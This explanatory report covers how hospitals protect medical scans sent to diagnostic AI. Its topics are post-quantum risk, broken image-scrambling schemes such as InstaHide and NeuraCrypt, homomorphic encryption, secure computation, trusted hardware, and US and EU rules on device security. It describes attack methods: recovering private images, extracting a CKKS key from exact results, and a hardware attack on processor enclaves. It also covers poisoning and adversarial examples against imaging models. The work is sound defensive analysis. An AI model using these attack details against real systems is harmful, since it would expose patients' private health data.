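A stolen scan can't be cancelled like a credit card, and it can reveal an inherited disease or a past cancer for the rest of the patient's life. A child scanned in 2026 may still need the scan kept private in 2090. An attacker can copy encrypted scans today and wait for better ways to break the encryption, so the hospital has to choose encryption that will stay secure after its current computers are replaced.

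AES with a 256-bit key should hold up well. Abba and colleagues explain that Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum attack on such ciphers, would reduce the work of guessing the key to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

The weak point is key exchange, because a large quantum computer could find the secret numbers in the TLS exchange described above, then decrypt any traffic an attacker had recorded. It could also break RSA, which some systems use to encrypt their archive keys. TLS 1.3 can add key exchange based on lattice problems, which are meant to resist quantum computers, although new attacks in late 2026 have led cryptographers to re-examine some of these problems. Brüggemann and colleagues found no medical service using TLS 1.3, but their scanning tool may not have offered it.

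A hospital can re-encrypt its archive keys with a newer method, as it does when it replaces a master key. This protects the copies it still holds, but a copy stolen earlier along with its encrypted keys has only the old protection. Scans that will stay sensitive the longest should therefore move to the newer methods first.

Long-term storage is also a practical problem for chaotic ciphers. Decryption has to reproduce every chaotic value exactly, and a computer that rounds the last decimal place differently will produce a different sequence after a few dozen steps. A hospital that replaces its PACS decades from now might therefore be unable to decrypt its older scans.

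## Can a model read a scan that stays encrypted?

A model can read an encrypted scan, but slowly. AES and TLS protect a scan on its way to a model, but ordinary software has to decrypt the pixels before the model can read them, so a company that runs the model in its cloud can see every scan. Homomorphic encryption prevents this by allowing computation on encrypted data, but a full network then takes seconds or minutes to read even a small image. The fastest systems encrypt only a short summary that a computer inside the hospital has already calculated from the unencrypted scan. Researchers have also tried schemes that need less computation, which scramble the pixels but leave a pattern that an ordinary network can learn. Other researchers have broken the best-known of these schemes.

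### Scrambled images

In 2018 Masayuki Tanaka proposed learnable image encryption, which divides an image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, then reverses and shuffles the values inside each block according to a secret rule. The result looks like noise to a person, but a network whose first layer handles one block at a time can still learn from it, because the rule changes the same feature in the same way in every block.

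Using the same secret rule on every block also helps an attacker. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 3,136 blocks, so a patient who has the original and encrypted versions of their own scan has 3,136 examples of how the rule works. The outline of the body also stays visible in the encrypted scan, as it does when software encrypts each block separately with AES.

InstaHide, which its designers presented in 2020, scrambles every image differently. To hide a chest X-ray, the program does the following:

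1. It picks one other private scan and two pictures from a large public collection such as ImageNet.
2. It blends the four in random proportions.
3. It flips the sign of each pixel at random, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1.

For one pixel, the blend might be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.21, and the program would publish either 0.21 or −0.21. InstaHide's designers wrote on the blog Off the Convex Path that networks trained on such images reached about 90 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, with less than 5 per cent extra computation. They conjectured that extracting information could take Nᵏ⁻² steps, where N is the number of public pictures and k the number of images in each blend. With ten million public pictures and k = 4, that is 10¹⁴ steps.

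They also published a challenge of 5,000 scrambled images made from 100 private ones. Each private image appeared in 50 versions, as it would if a network trained on the collection for 50 passes. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered all 100. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips, and trained a network to judge whether two scrambled images contained the same private one. This let them sort the 5,000 into groups. The private image stayed the same within a group while the images mixed with it changed, so they could treat the other images as noise and solve for the private one. The attack never searched for the public pictures, so it avoided the conjectured 10¹⁴ steps.

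The attack took about 11 hours on graphics processors. InstaHide's designers called the recovered images vague, with unclear areas and shifted colours, but Carlini and colleagues described them as nearly identical to the originals. A separate attack recovered every pixel exactly by trying all 2³² starting values of the weak random number generator in the challenge software. Using that generator was a programming mistake, which the designers promised to fix.

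The designers' better argument was that a hospital asking for a diagnosis releases only one scrambled version of each scan, so an attacker has nothing to group. But Carlini and colleagues also built an attack that needs only one version if the attacker knows the collection of public pictures. It rebuilt images almost perfectly in all but a small share of cases. A hospital could keep its choice of public pictures secret, but its patients' privacy would then depend on nobody discovering that choice.

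In 2021, a team led by Adam Yala introduced NeuraCrypt, a method for encoding X-rays. Each hospital passes its images through a neural network with secret random weights, then publishes the outputs with their diagnoses. Yala's team released a challenge in which attackers had to match original X-rays to their encoded versions. A group that included Nicholas Carlini solved it perfectly the same year, starting with a method barely better than guessing and improving it in steps. Each hospital used the same secret network for all its X-rays, so each correct match revealed a little more about that network.

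### Why a learnable disguise has to leak

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to schemes nobody has invented yet. If a network trained on scrambled scans is right at least 51 per cent of the time, an attacker can choose two collections of n scans that differ only in one patient, with the same diagnosis in both, and do better than chance at guessing which one the hospital scrambled. The advantage is at least of the order of 1/n, which for 10,000 scans might be a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a small leak, comparable to what differential privacy allows, but good encryption leaves an advantage too small for anyone ever to observe.

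Their result for schemes that scramble images and labels separately, as InstaHide does, is more serious. If a model can read many unrelated yes-or-no features from scrambled images even slightly better than chance, an attacker can tell apart the scrambled versions of two random images by a margin that does not shrink as the collection grows.

An attacker can use models that read encrypted scans to work out which patient a scan belongs to. Suppose the attacker trains models that each read one feature, such as whether the heart looks enlarged or the left lung is brighter than the right, and are correct 60 per cent of the time. With 100 unrelated features, two patients will differ on about 50. If the attacker picks the patient who matches more of the models' answers on those 50, the choice will be right about 92 per cent of the time, provided the models' errors are independent.

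If an ordinary network can learn from scrambled images, no supplier can truthfully promise that they are as secret as encrypted ones. The proofs do not show that an attacker can rebuild the picture, though, and a scheme might still make attacks difficult. The proofs don't apply to homomorphic encryption, because the model's answers come out encrypted and only the hospital has the key.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

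Craig Gentry built the first encryption scheme that allowed any calculation on encrypted data in 2009. Most encrypted neural networks now use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, because it handles fractions. To encrypt a pixel x, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, and uses its secret key s to calculate

b = a × s + 1,000x + e  (mod 100,000)

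The hospital sends the pair (a, b). With the toy key s = 7, a pixel of 0.6 might become (41,523, 91,263) with an error of 2, and a pixel of 0.3 might become (12,346, 86,721) with an error of −1. The server adds the pairs without knowing s and gets (53,869, 77,984). The hospital removes the mask:

77,984 − 53,869 × 7 = 901  (mod 100,000)

and divides by 1,000 to get 0.901. The true sum is 0.9, and the rest is error. In real CKKS, a, b and s are polynomials with N coefficients, where N, the ring size, is a power of two. One encrypted file, or ciphertext, then holds up to N/2 values, and the server can add or multiply all of them at once.

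Multiplication is harder because it also multiplies the scale. If the server multiplies 0.6 by a weight of 0.5, both stored with a scale of 1,000, the result has a scale of a million. The server divides everything by 1,000 to bring the scale back to 1,000, which shrinks the modulus from 100,000 to 100 and uses up nearly all the room in the toy example. Real systems start with a modulus hundreds or thousands of bits long so that the server can multiply many times in a row.

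Most of a neural network consists of weighted sums, which need only additions and multiplications. The awkward part is the non-linear step between layers, which typically replaces negative sums with zero. The server can't do this because it can't see which sums are negative, so it uses a polynomial instead. For sums between −1 and 1, the best-fitting curve of degree 2 is

0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²

This gives 0.46 at x = 0.5, where the right answer is 0.5, and −0.04 at x = −0.5, where the right answer is 0. Outside the range it fails badly. At x = −3 it gives 2.8 instead of 0, so a scan much brighter than the developer expected could ruin the calculation without warning. A higher-degree curve fits better but needs more multiplications in a row.

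When the modulus runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, which is called bootstrapping. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of its secret key, and the server runs the decryption formula on encrypted numbers. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with room for more multiplications. Decryption involves taking the remainder after a division, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the server also approximates this step with a polynomial, using up part of the new room. If the refreshed modulus allowed 25 multiplications and the refresh used 15, the network would have 10 left before the next refresh.

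Deep networks therefore need large rings. A longer modulus makes a ciphertext easier to attack, and a larger ring offsets this. At the usual level of security, a ring of 8,192 allows a modulus of about 218 bits, and a ring of 65,536, a common choice for systems that refresh, allows one roughly eight times as long. Larger rings also make files and keys larger. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) say in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* that designers arrange their networks to need as few refreshes as possible. Even so, moving values between positions in a ciphertext, which every layer of filters requires, takes more than half the total time.

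### What the speeds measure

Njungle and colleagues ran whole networks on encrypted images, and their paper lists the running times of earlier systems from teams led by Lee, Kim, Rovida and Cheon. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026) covers another system, NeuJeans, which reads larger photographs. The table compares these with a November 2025 study of lung tissue, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (Amin, Hasan and colleagues).

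| System | Work done on encrypted data | Time per image | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2022 | ResNet-20, 32 × 32 photograph | 2,271 s | One image, one processor thread |
| Kim, 2023 | Same | 255 s | One image |
| Rovida, 2024 | Same | 331 s | One image, 15 GB of memory |
| Cheon, 2024 | Same | 15.8 s | Average over 512 images, 370 GB |
| Njungle and colleagues | Same | 8.9 s | Average over 512 images, 99 GB |
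| Njungle and colleagues | ResNet-34, 32 × 32 photograph | 28.1 s | Average over 256 images, 247 GB |
| NeuJeans | ResNet-50, ImageNet photograph | 56.1 s | 74.1% accuracy on 3,000 images |
| Amin and colleagues | Final layer, 768-number summary | 0.066 s | Average over 1,092 images, 0.4 GB |

The 8.9 seconds per image is an average over a batch of 512, which takes about 76 minutes. That may suit overnight research but not an emergency department with one urgent scan. The images are also small; a 224 × 224 X-ray has 49 times as many pixels. A chest CT of 157 million values has about 600 slices of 512 × 512. If a hospital shrank each slice to the size of an ImageNet photograph and ran it through ResNet-50 at the speed of NeuJeans, one patient's scan would take more than nine hours.

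Amin and colleagues avoided this by encrypting only a summary of each image. Each hospital uses a vision transformer on its own computer to condense each unencrypted tissue image of 200 × 200 pixels into 768 numbers. It encrypts those numbers and sends them to a server, which applies one final layer. The encrypted summary takes up 326 kilobytes per image, compared with 9,794 for all 120,000 pixel values. That is still about a hundred times the size of the unencrypted summary, whereas AES encryption adds only a few bytes.

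Most of the computation therefore happens at the hospital. The final layer has about 2,300 weights for three possible diagnoses, which a laptop could apply in far less than a millisecond. A hospital that can already run the transformer gains no privacy by sending the last step elsewhere. Doing so makes sense mainly if a supplier wants to keep its final weights secret or several hospitals want to share them.

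Amin and colleagues' accuracy fell from 96.12 to 90.02 per cent with encryption, which they blame on the approximate arithmetic in CKKS. Nguyen and colleagues also encrypted a summary and computed only the final layer, but their accuracy matched the unencrypted model on all five of their collections, with relative errors in the raw scores of at most 0.03 per cent. The more likely cause is that Amin and colleagues replaced the last non-linear step with a degree-2 polynomial. The server could have avoided this by returning the raw scores and letting the hospital finish the calculation after decryption.

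The published method also averages the summaries of three images, one from each hospital, before it classifies them. The result can be right for all three patients only if they have the same diagnosis, which a hospital would not know in advance. The 66 milliseconds is a fair measure of how long the arithmetic takes, but the study does not show that the system can diagnose one patient's slide.

In the design by Nguyen and colleagues, the computer that sees the readable image can be a gateway inside the hospital, under the hospital's control. It holds the secret key and serves many devices, so phones and tablets need neither the key nor a copy of the model. The hospital has to trust this gateway, as they acknowledge, since anyone who breaks into it sees every scan.

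### Splitting a scan between computers

Secure multi-party computation gives each of several computers a random-looking share of the data, and they calculate the answer together. For example, a hospital can split a pixel of 60 into 200 and 116, because 200 + 116 = 316, which is 60 mod 256. Neither computer can learn anything about the pixel from its share alone. To multiply the pixel by a weight of 3, each computer multiplies its own share by 3. The results are 88 and 92 (mod 256), which add up to 180, the right answer.

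If the weight is also secret, the computers need help. They start with shares of three random numbers u, v and w, where w = u × v. To multiply x by y, they reveal only d = x − u and f = y − v, which look random, and then use

x × y = w + d × v + f × u + d × f

With x = 6, y = 4, u = 5 and v = 9, the computers reveal d = 1 and f = −5 and calculate 45 + 9 − 25 − 5 = 24. Every secret multiplication requires an exchange of messages, and checking whether a sum is negative requires many more. The method can do this check exactly, without a polynomial, but Nguyen and colleagues say its main limit is the volume of communication.

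The method is secure only if the computers don't pool their shares. In a three-computer design such as SecureNN, separate organisations have to run the computers, and two departments of one cloud company would not be independent enough. Two-computer designs such as Gazelle let the hospital keep one share. The hospital then doesn't have to trust a third party for secrecy, but its own computer has to take part throughout. Kaissis and co-workers applied secret shares to chest X-rays in 2021.

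Reading an encrypted image requires a lot of network traffic. Cheetah, a 2022 two-computer system by Zhicong Huang and co-workers, ran ResNet-50 on one photograph in under two and a half minutes over a long-distance connection. The computers exchanged 2.3 gigabytes, about 15,000 times the size of the picture. At that rate, a 600-slice CT would need about 1.4 terabytes of traffic.

### A sealed area inside the processor

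Trusted hardware decrypts the scan, but only inside a protected part of a processor. The chip encrypts everything it writes to memory, so the cloud company's staff and other software can read only encrypted data. Before sending a scan, the hospital requests an attestation from the chip, which is a digital signature over a hash of the software loaded in the protected area. If the hash matches the version the hospital has checked, it sends the scan encrypted with a key that only the protected area can use.

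The model runs its normal arithmetic, so there is almost no delay and no loss of accuracy. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and co-workers tested the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 graphics processor and found that it slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The delay came mainly from encrypted traffic between processors. They did not test scans, but an imaging model does the same kind of arithmetic.

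In exchange, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can touch the machine. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than 1,000 dollars to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips, including keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a data centre employee could carry it out but a remote criminal could not.

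| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Where the readable scan exists | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | That the underlying mathematical problem stays hard | Only at the hospital | 56 s for ResNet-50 on one photograph |
| Secure multi-party computation | That the computers don't pool their shares | Only at the hospital | Under 2.5 minutes and 2.3 GB for ResNet-50 on one photograph |
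| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer and whoever can touch the machine | Inside the supplier's processor | Less than 7% slower on most language-model queries |

The times come from different machines, so they show only roughly how slow each method is. For a full CT, trusted hardware is the only one of the three methods that a busy department could use today. A hospital that distrusts the cloud company itself would do better to run the model on its own computer.

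### What encryption leaves open

Encryption hides the scan but doesn't make the model's answer correct. If an attacker alters an X-ray before the hospital encrypts it, the server calculates the same wrong diagnosis it would from the readable image. The server also can't check the image for tampering, because the image stays encrypted.

A dishonest server can change the answer without reading it. In the toy example, adding 500 to b raises the decrypted value by 0.5, which would turn a disease score of 0.2 into 0.7. An authentication tag like the one in AES-GCM can't protect the calculation, because homomorphic encryption has to let the server change encrypted values. The hospital could include scans with known answers and check the results, but a server that altered only a few answers would probably go undetected. Trusted hardware has an advantage here because attestation shows which software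 ran.

CKKS has its own weakness, which Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described in 2021. The decrypted result contains the error, so someone who knows the ciphertext and the exact result can remove the error from the equation and solve for the key. In the toy example, a server that knew the answer was exactly 0.901 could calculate 77,984 − 901 = 77,083 and solve 53,869 × s = 77,083 (mod 100,000) to get the key, 7. Before sending exact decrypted scores back to the supplier, for instance in a quality report, the hospital should always add enough random noise to hide the error.

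Encryption protects only the patient whose scan the model is reading. Patients in the training data are still exposed to membership inference, because anyone who can submit scans and decrypt the results sees the model's scores. Encryption would also make such an attack harder for the supplier to notice, because the supplier could no longer see the submitted scans.

### The November 2026 attack on lattices

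The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of finding s from many pairs (a, b) when each b contains a small error. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors and usually study it as a question about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The plain version needs a separate long list of random numbers for every encrypted value. CKKS uses the ring version, in which one polynomial serves N values. This makes files far smaller and arithmetic far faster, but it also gives the lattice a repeating structure that an attacker might exploit.

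On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits this structure. A group of cryptographers who had seen the work in advance responded the same day, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a lattice made of a fixed number of components, each with ring size n, they give the running time as

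n^(O(log n))

The "O" notation omits a constant factor. With the best earlier attacks, doubling n roughly squares the work if everything else stays the same, so the new attack's advantage grows as the ring gets larger.

The algorithm is nowhere near breaking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Ignoring the hidden constants, the formula gives about 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256. But CIRG found that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. Because the constants matter so much, nobody can use the formula alone to estimate how many operations it would take to break CKKS.

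ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding components while keeping the ring dimension n at 256. CKKS enlarges the ring instead. Amin and colleagues used a single component with a ring dimension of 8,192, which is 32 times that of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and systems that refresh their ciphertexts commonly use 65,536. Amin and colleagues' ring is a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, the family that the algorithm attacks.

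CKKS is not necessarily easier to break than ML-KEM, because the new attack also needs more computation on a larger ring. But CKKS designers rely on the large ring to make up for a very long modulus, so if it gives less protection against quantum computers than they believed, their security margin is smaller than they calculated. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warns that the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of components all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CIRG's estimates of the computation an attack needs cover the standards but not CKKS.

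Few people have commented directly on homomorphic encryption. The clearest statement came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not an academic cryptographer. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, he called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". He said they affect CKKS and a related scheme, BFV, but not GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain learning with errors. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asked for new methods of computing on encrypted data "at least as a backup".

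Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who helped design several early homomorphic schemes, was calmer. Asked about systems such as banking, he told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Anthropic said the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

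Doubts about structure are older than this result. In June, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that earlier attacks had already done too much damage to ideal lattices, the kind used in Gentry's original scheme. A well-known proof that the ring version is hard assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard. Damage to that assumption doesn't break CKKS, but it removes one reason to trust it.

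On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies say these are unrelated to the lattice papers. The weaknesses could matter more for trusted hardware, since today's chips generally sign their attestations with older methods that a quantum computer would also break.

No known computer can use the new algorithm to read a scan encrypted with CKKS, and Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. The difficulty is again how long the scan must stay secret. CIRG encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that a message stays safe if one of them fails. That works for sending a scan, but a server that computes on a CKKS ciphertext has to receive it without any other layer of encryption and could keep a copy. The hospital can re-encrypt its own archive later,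 but not the server's copy. A child's brain scan is therefore a poor candidate for an outside homomorphic service, and the hospital should plan how to move to a different scheme before it signs up for such a service.

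## What must a diagnostic system show before and after it enters a clinic?

In the United States, a manufacturer must show the FDA that it can find and fix security flaws in its product, but no rule yet requires it to test a diagnostic model against adversarial examples or poisoned data. European law names those attacks, but the rule won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Hospitals also have duties. The publicly recorded incidents involved their ordinary computers, networks and staff access, and none is known to have involved an attack on a diagnostic model.

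### What US law requires and what the FDA only recommends

The U.S. law *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* (Section 524B) has applied since March 2023 to companies that ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts even a USB port as an ability to connect, so a model that receives scans from a PACS qualifies.

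The FDA's February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, explains how to meet the law and recommends much more than the law requires.

| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to find, fix and disclose them | Records of how long each fix took |
| Updates | Regular fixes for known flaws, and urgent ones for critical flaws | A description of the whole path from the update server to the device |
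| Components | A software bill of materials, which lists every piece of software in the product | Each component's known flaws and the date its support ends |
| Design | Processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security | A threat model, a separate security risk assessment and penetration tests |

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must persuade the FDA's reviewers that it has satisfied the law in another way. Breaking the law's design and patching requirements is a prohibited act. The February edition changed little. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that it replaced references to the FDA's old quality rule with references to the new one, which is binding.

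The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages on it. Following this advice would change how companies build imaging software, because the designers of DICOM assumed the network could be trusted.

Section 524B applies when a company files a submission, so a detector that the FDA cleared in 2021 may never have met its requirements. The company must comply if it later makes a change that needs a new submission. A hospital should therefore ask when the FDA last reviewed the version it is being offered.

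### The draft on AI

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or worsen: data poisoning, model inversion or theft, evasion (which includes adversarial examples), data leakage, overfitting, bias, and performance drift, in which a model gets worse as its inputs change.

It is almost certainly still a draft. The FDA labelled it as one in July 2026, and the security company Blue Goat Cyber still called it a draft on 22 October. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its plans for the fiscal year that ended in September.

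The FDA's draft names the right threats but sets a weak minimum for testing. It asks for at least fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed files to see whether it crashes, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Neither would normally reveal that a model is easy to fool, because an adversarial CT is a valid file that arrives by the normal route. A company could pass both tests with a model whose accuracy falls to zero under a standard attack.

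Some of the suggested protections are also poorly suited to the threats they target. For data poisoning, the FDA suggests cryptographic hashes, which can't expose images that were poisoned before they were hashed. For evasion, it suggests checking that inputs follow expected patterns, but a scan with an invisible change would usually pass. Its suggestion to use adversarial training is better because the agency also asks companies to report how much accuracy they gave up for robustness.

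### The HIPAA Security Rule

The HIPAA Security Rule already requires US hospitals and their suppliers to control access to systems that hold electronic patient data and to record activity on them. It treats encryption as "addressable", so a hospital can use an alternative if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable.

The health department proposed a stricter version in December 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, the proposal would require encryption, multifactor login, separated networks and yearly penetration tests. Suppliers would also have to verify their technical safeguards. The department received nearly 5,000 comments. A hospital IT association and more than 100 health systems and other providers asked it to withdraw the proposal because of the cost and deadlines.

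The final rule was due in May 2026, but the department has moved it to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that only the less controversial parts will make it into the final rule. Hospitals can already do everything in the proposal, so they should not wait for the rule.

A separate change to the HIPAA Privacy Rule became final in November 2026, as The National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains. From July 2027, hospitals will have to send records to health apps that patients choose. This gives patients more control, but it may also put more scans in apps that HIPAA and its security rules generally don't cover.

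### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to tell hospitals what network protection the product needs. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that governments appoint to check devices.

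The AI Act adds requirements for AI devices that need a notified body's approval, which it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies to medical devices directly, but manufacturers can include its requirements in their existing device procedures. One notified body could therefore check both sets of requirements.

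In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but the new date holds even if the standards aren't ready.

The Act covers systems already on the market before that date only if the manufacturer significantly changes their design afterwards. This test applies to each type and model, so a hospital could apparently buy a detector in 2029 that never had to meet Article 15 because the company launched that model in 2027. Different terms apply to systems meant for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the postponement affects these systems.

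The rules could change again before 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission may limit the AI Act's application where another law has similar AI requirements. The EU is also revising the Medical Device Regulation. Any limit should keep Article 15's list of attacks, because the device rules require information security only in general terms.

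### The main technical standards

Regulators leave much of the detail to technical standards. The main ones are:

- ISO 13485 describes a quality management system for device manufacturers, and the FDA's new quality rule makes it binding in the United States.
- ISO 14971 covers safety risks, such as a device that injures a patient or delays treatment.
- AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 cover security risks and explain how to connect them to the safety analysis.
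- IEC 81001-5-1 describes how to develop and maintain health software securely.
- ANSI/ISA 62443-4-1 does the same for industrial control systems, and the FDA accepts it as a possible framework for devices.
- AAMI CR515, from 2025, gives detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

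### Compliance for one lung-nodule detector

Suppose a company wants to sell a detector that marks possible nodules on chest CTs. The detector runs on a server inside the hospital, receives scans from the image archive (PACS) and sends back marks for the radiologist. The company starts with a threat model, which lists what an attacker could do at each step and how the company will prevent it. The threat model in this example combines the FDA's recommendations with attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

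| What an attacker might do | Protection | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Send a malformed scan to crash or take over the server | Run the file reader with few access rights | Fuzz testing |
| Alter a scan on its way to the detector | Encrypt the connection and check signatures | Send altered and unsigned scans |
| Make an invisible change that hides a nodule | Adversarial training, or a stated limit on robustness | An adaptive white-box attack |
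| Poison the training data or pretrained weights | Record where each scan, label and file of weights came from | Search for triggers |
| Work out who was in the training data | Limit access to exact scores, or train with differential privacy | A patient-by-patient audit |
| Install a false update | Sign every update | Try to install a forged one |

In fuzz testing, a program makes thousands of damaged copies of a valid CT file, for example by stating in the header that the file has 600 slices when it has 599. The detector should reject each damaged file and move on to the next patient. A crash may reveal a flaw that an attacker could use to run their own software on the server.

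The company also has to show that the detector works. In the draft, the FDA says that test scans should generally come from hospitals that did not supply training data, and suggests at least three sites in different parts of the United States. This can also help with security, because a model trained on one hospital's poisoned scans is easier to catch if someone elsewhere chose the test scans, although a hidden trigger would still go unnoticed.

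The software bill of materials would list components such as the operating system, the library that reads DICOM files and the deep-learning framework. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the DICOM library on 1 March. The company can look up which versions of the detector contain the flaw. If the company releases a patch on 20 March and the last hospital installs it on 10 June, the company took 19 days to release the patch and the hospitals took up to 82 days to install it. The FDA recommends tracking both periods, as well as the share of known flaws that the company has fixed.

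Section 524B doesn't specify whether the required list of software components must include the model's weights or their origin. Pretrained weights can carry a backdoor, so a hospital should ask for this information separately.

Once the detector is in use, the company or the hospital can monitor its results, which mostly catches faults and broad attacks. If a hospital takes 500 chest scans a week and the detector usually marks 30 per cent of them, it should expect about 150 marked scans. Chance alone would rarely push the number below 120 or above 180. An update that halved the number of marked scans would stand out within a week, but an attacker who hid one patient's nodule would change the count by only one.

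The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that come to market through its 510(k) process, the usual route for AI devices. In this process, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A hospital that wants monitoring may have to write it into the contract.

The company will also want to retrain the detector, for instance on images from a new scanner. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA's system assumes a device will stay largely unchanged, so some changes require a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. For the detector, a sensible plan would work as follows:

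1. The company adds scans only from named hospitals and records who labelled them.
2. It tests the old and new versions on the same locked collection of scans.
3. It rejects the new version if it finds fewer nodules or raises more false alarms than the plan allows.
4. It repeats the attacks in the threat model, because retraining can undo robustness.
5. It signs the update, releases it to a few hospitals first and keeps the old version ready.

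The first and fourth steps matter most for security. Under an approved plan, a new version can reach patients without another FDA review. If the plan tests only accuracy, a backdoored version would probably pass.

### What the hospital has to do

A hospital can block many attacks by limiting which machines can connect to each other. The detector's server should be on its own part of the network, accept scans only from the PACS and have no open connection to the internet. The FDA recommends that manufacturers list every network port the product uses and the approved destinations, and the hospital can use that list to block everything else. An intruder who takes over an office computer would then have no direct route to the detector.

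A hospital's contract with its supplier should settle questions the law leaves open. The hospital should ask for an up-to-date software bill of materials, deadlines for security patches, prompt notice of any break-in and the date when support ends. The contract should also specify whether the supplier may keep scans or train on them. US hospitals need a HIPAA agreement with any supplier that handles patient data for them, but a standard agreement may not cover models in much detail. Suppliers who maintain systems remotely should have named accounts that the hospital opens only when needed.

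Access logs show who opened, changed or copied which scans. They are useful only if somebody reviews them, so the hospital should set automatic alerts for unusual activity. A radiologist may normally open 80 examinations in a day, but an account that exports 5,000 overnight should be investigated. The logs should be stored on a separate system so that an intruder who controls the PACS cannot delete them. In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals to keep any logs they control from high-risk AI systems for at least six months.

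Staff also need a way to work when the detector or the PACS fails. Losing the detector is manageable if radiologists still read every scan themselves, though they may need to change their reading order if the software normally puts urgent cases first. Losing the PACS is much worse, because radiologists may have to read urgent scans at the scanner's console and phone the results through. Hospitals should rehearse for these failures and keep backups where ransomware can't reach them.

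The American College of Radiology's (ACR) recognition programme, ARCH-AI, asks imaging departments to set up an AI oversight group, keep an inventory of their AI tools and monitor how well each one performs. The inventory is a good first step because a hospital needs to know which models it has installed in order to patch them. The ACR's joint guidance with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) on electronic patient information covers security more broadly, including access controls.

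### What has actually gone wrong

Ransomware has done the most visible damage. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread to hospitals around the world. Britain's National Audit Office reported that it affected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in the National Health Service, about 1 per cent of the total. In 2020, an attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn ambulances away, and a woman died after her ambulance went to another city. Prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death. An attack on Ireland's health service in 2021 cut many hospitals off from their imaging systems.

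Intruders have also reached stored scans. Northeast Radiology, a group of imaging centres in New York and Connecticut, found that intruders had accessed its PACS between April 2019 and January 2020. It notified 298,532 patients, and in 2025 it paid the US health department $350,000 to settle an investigation into its security.

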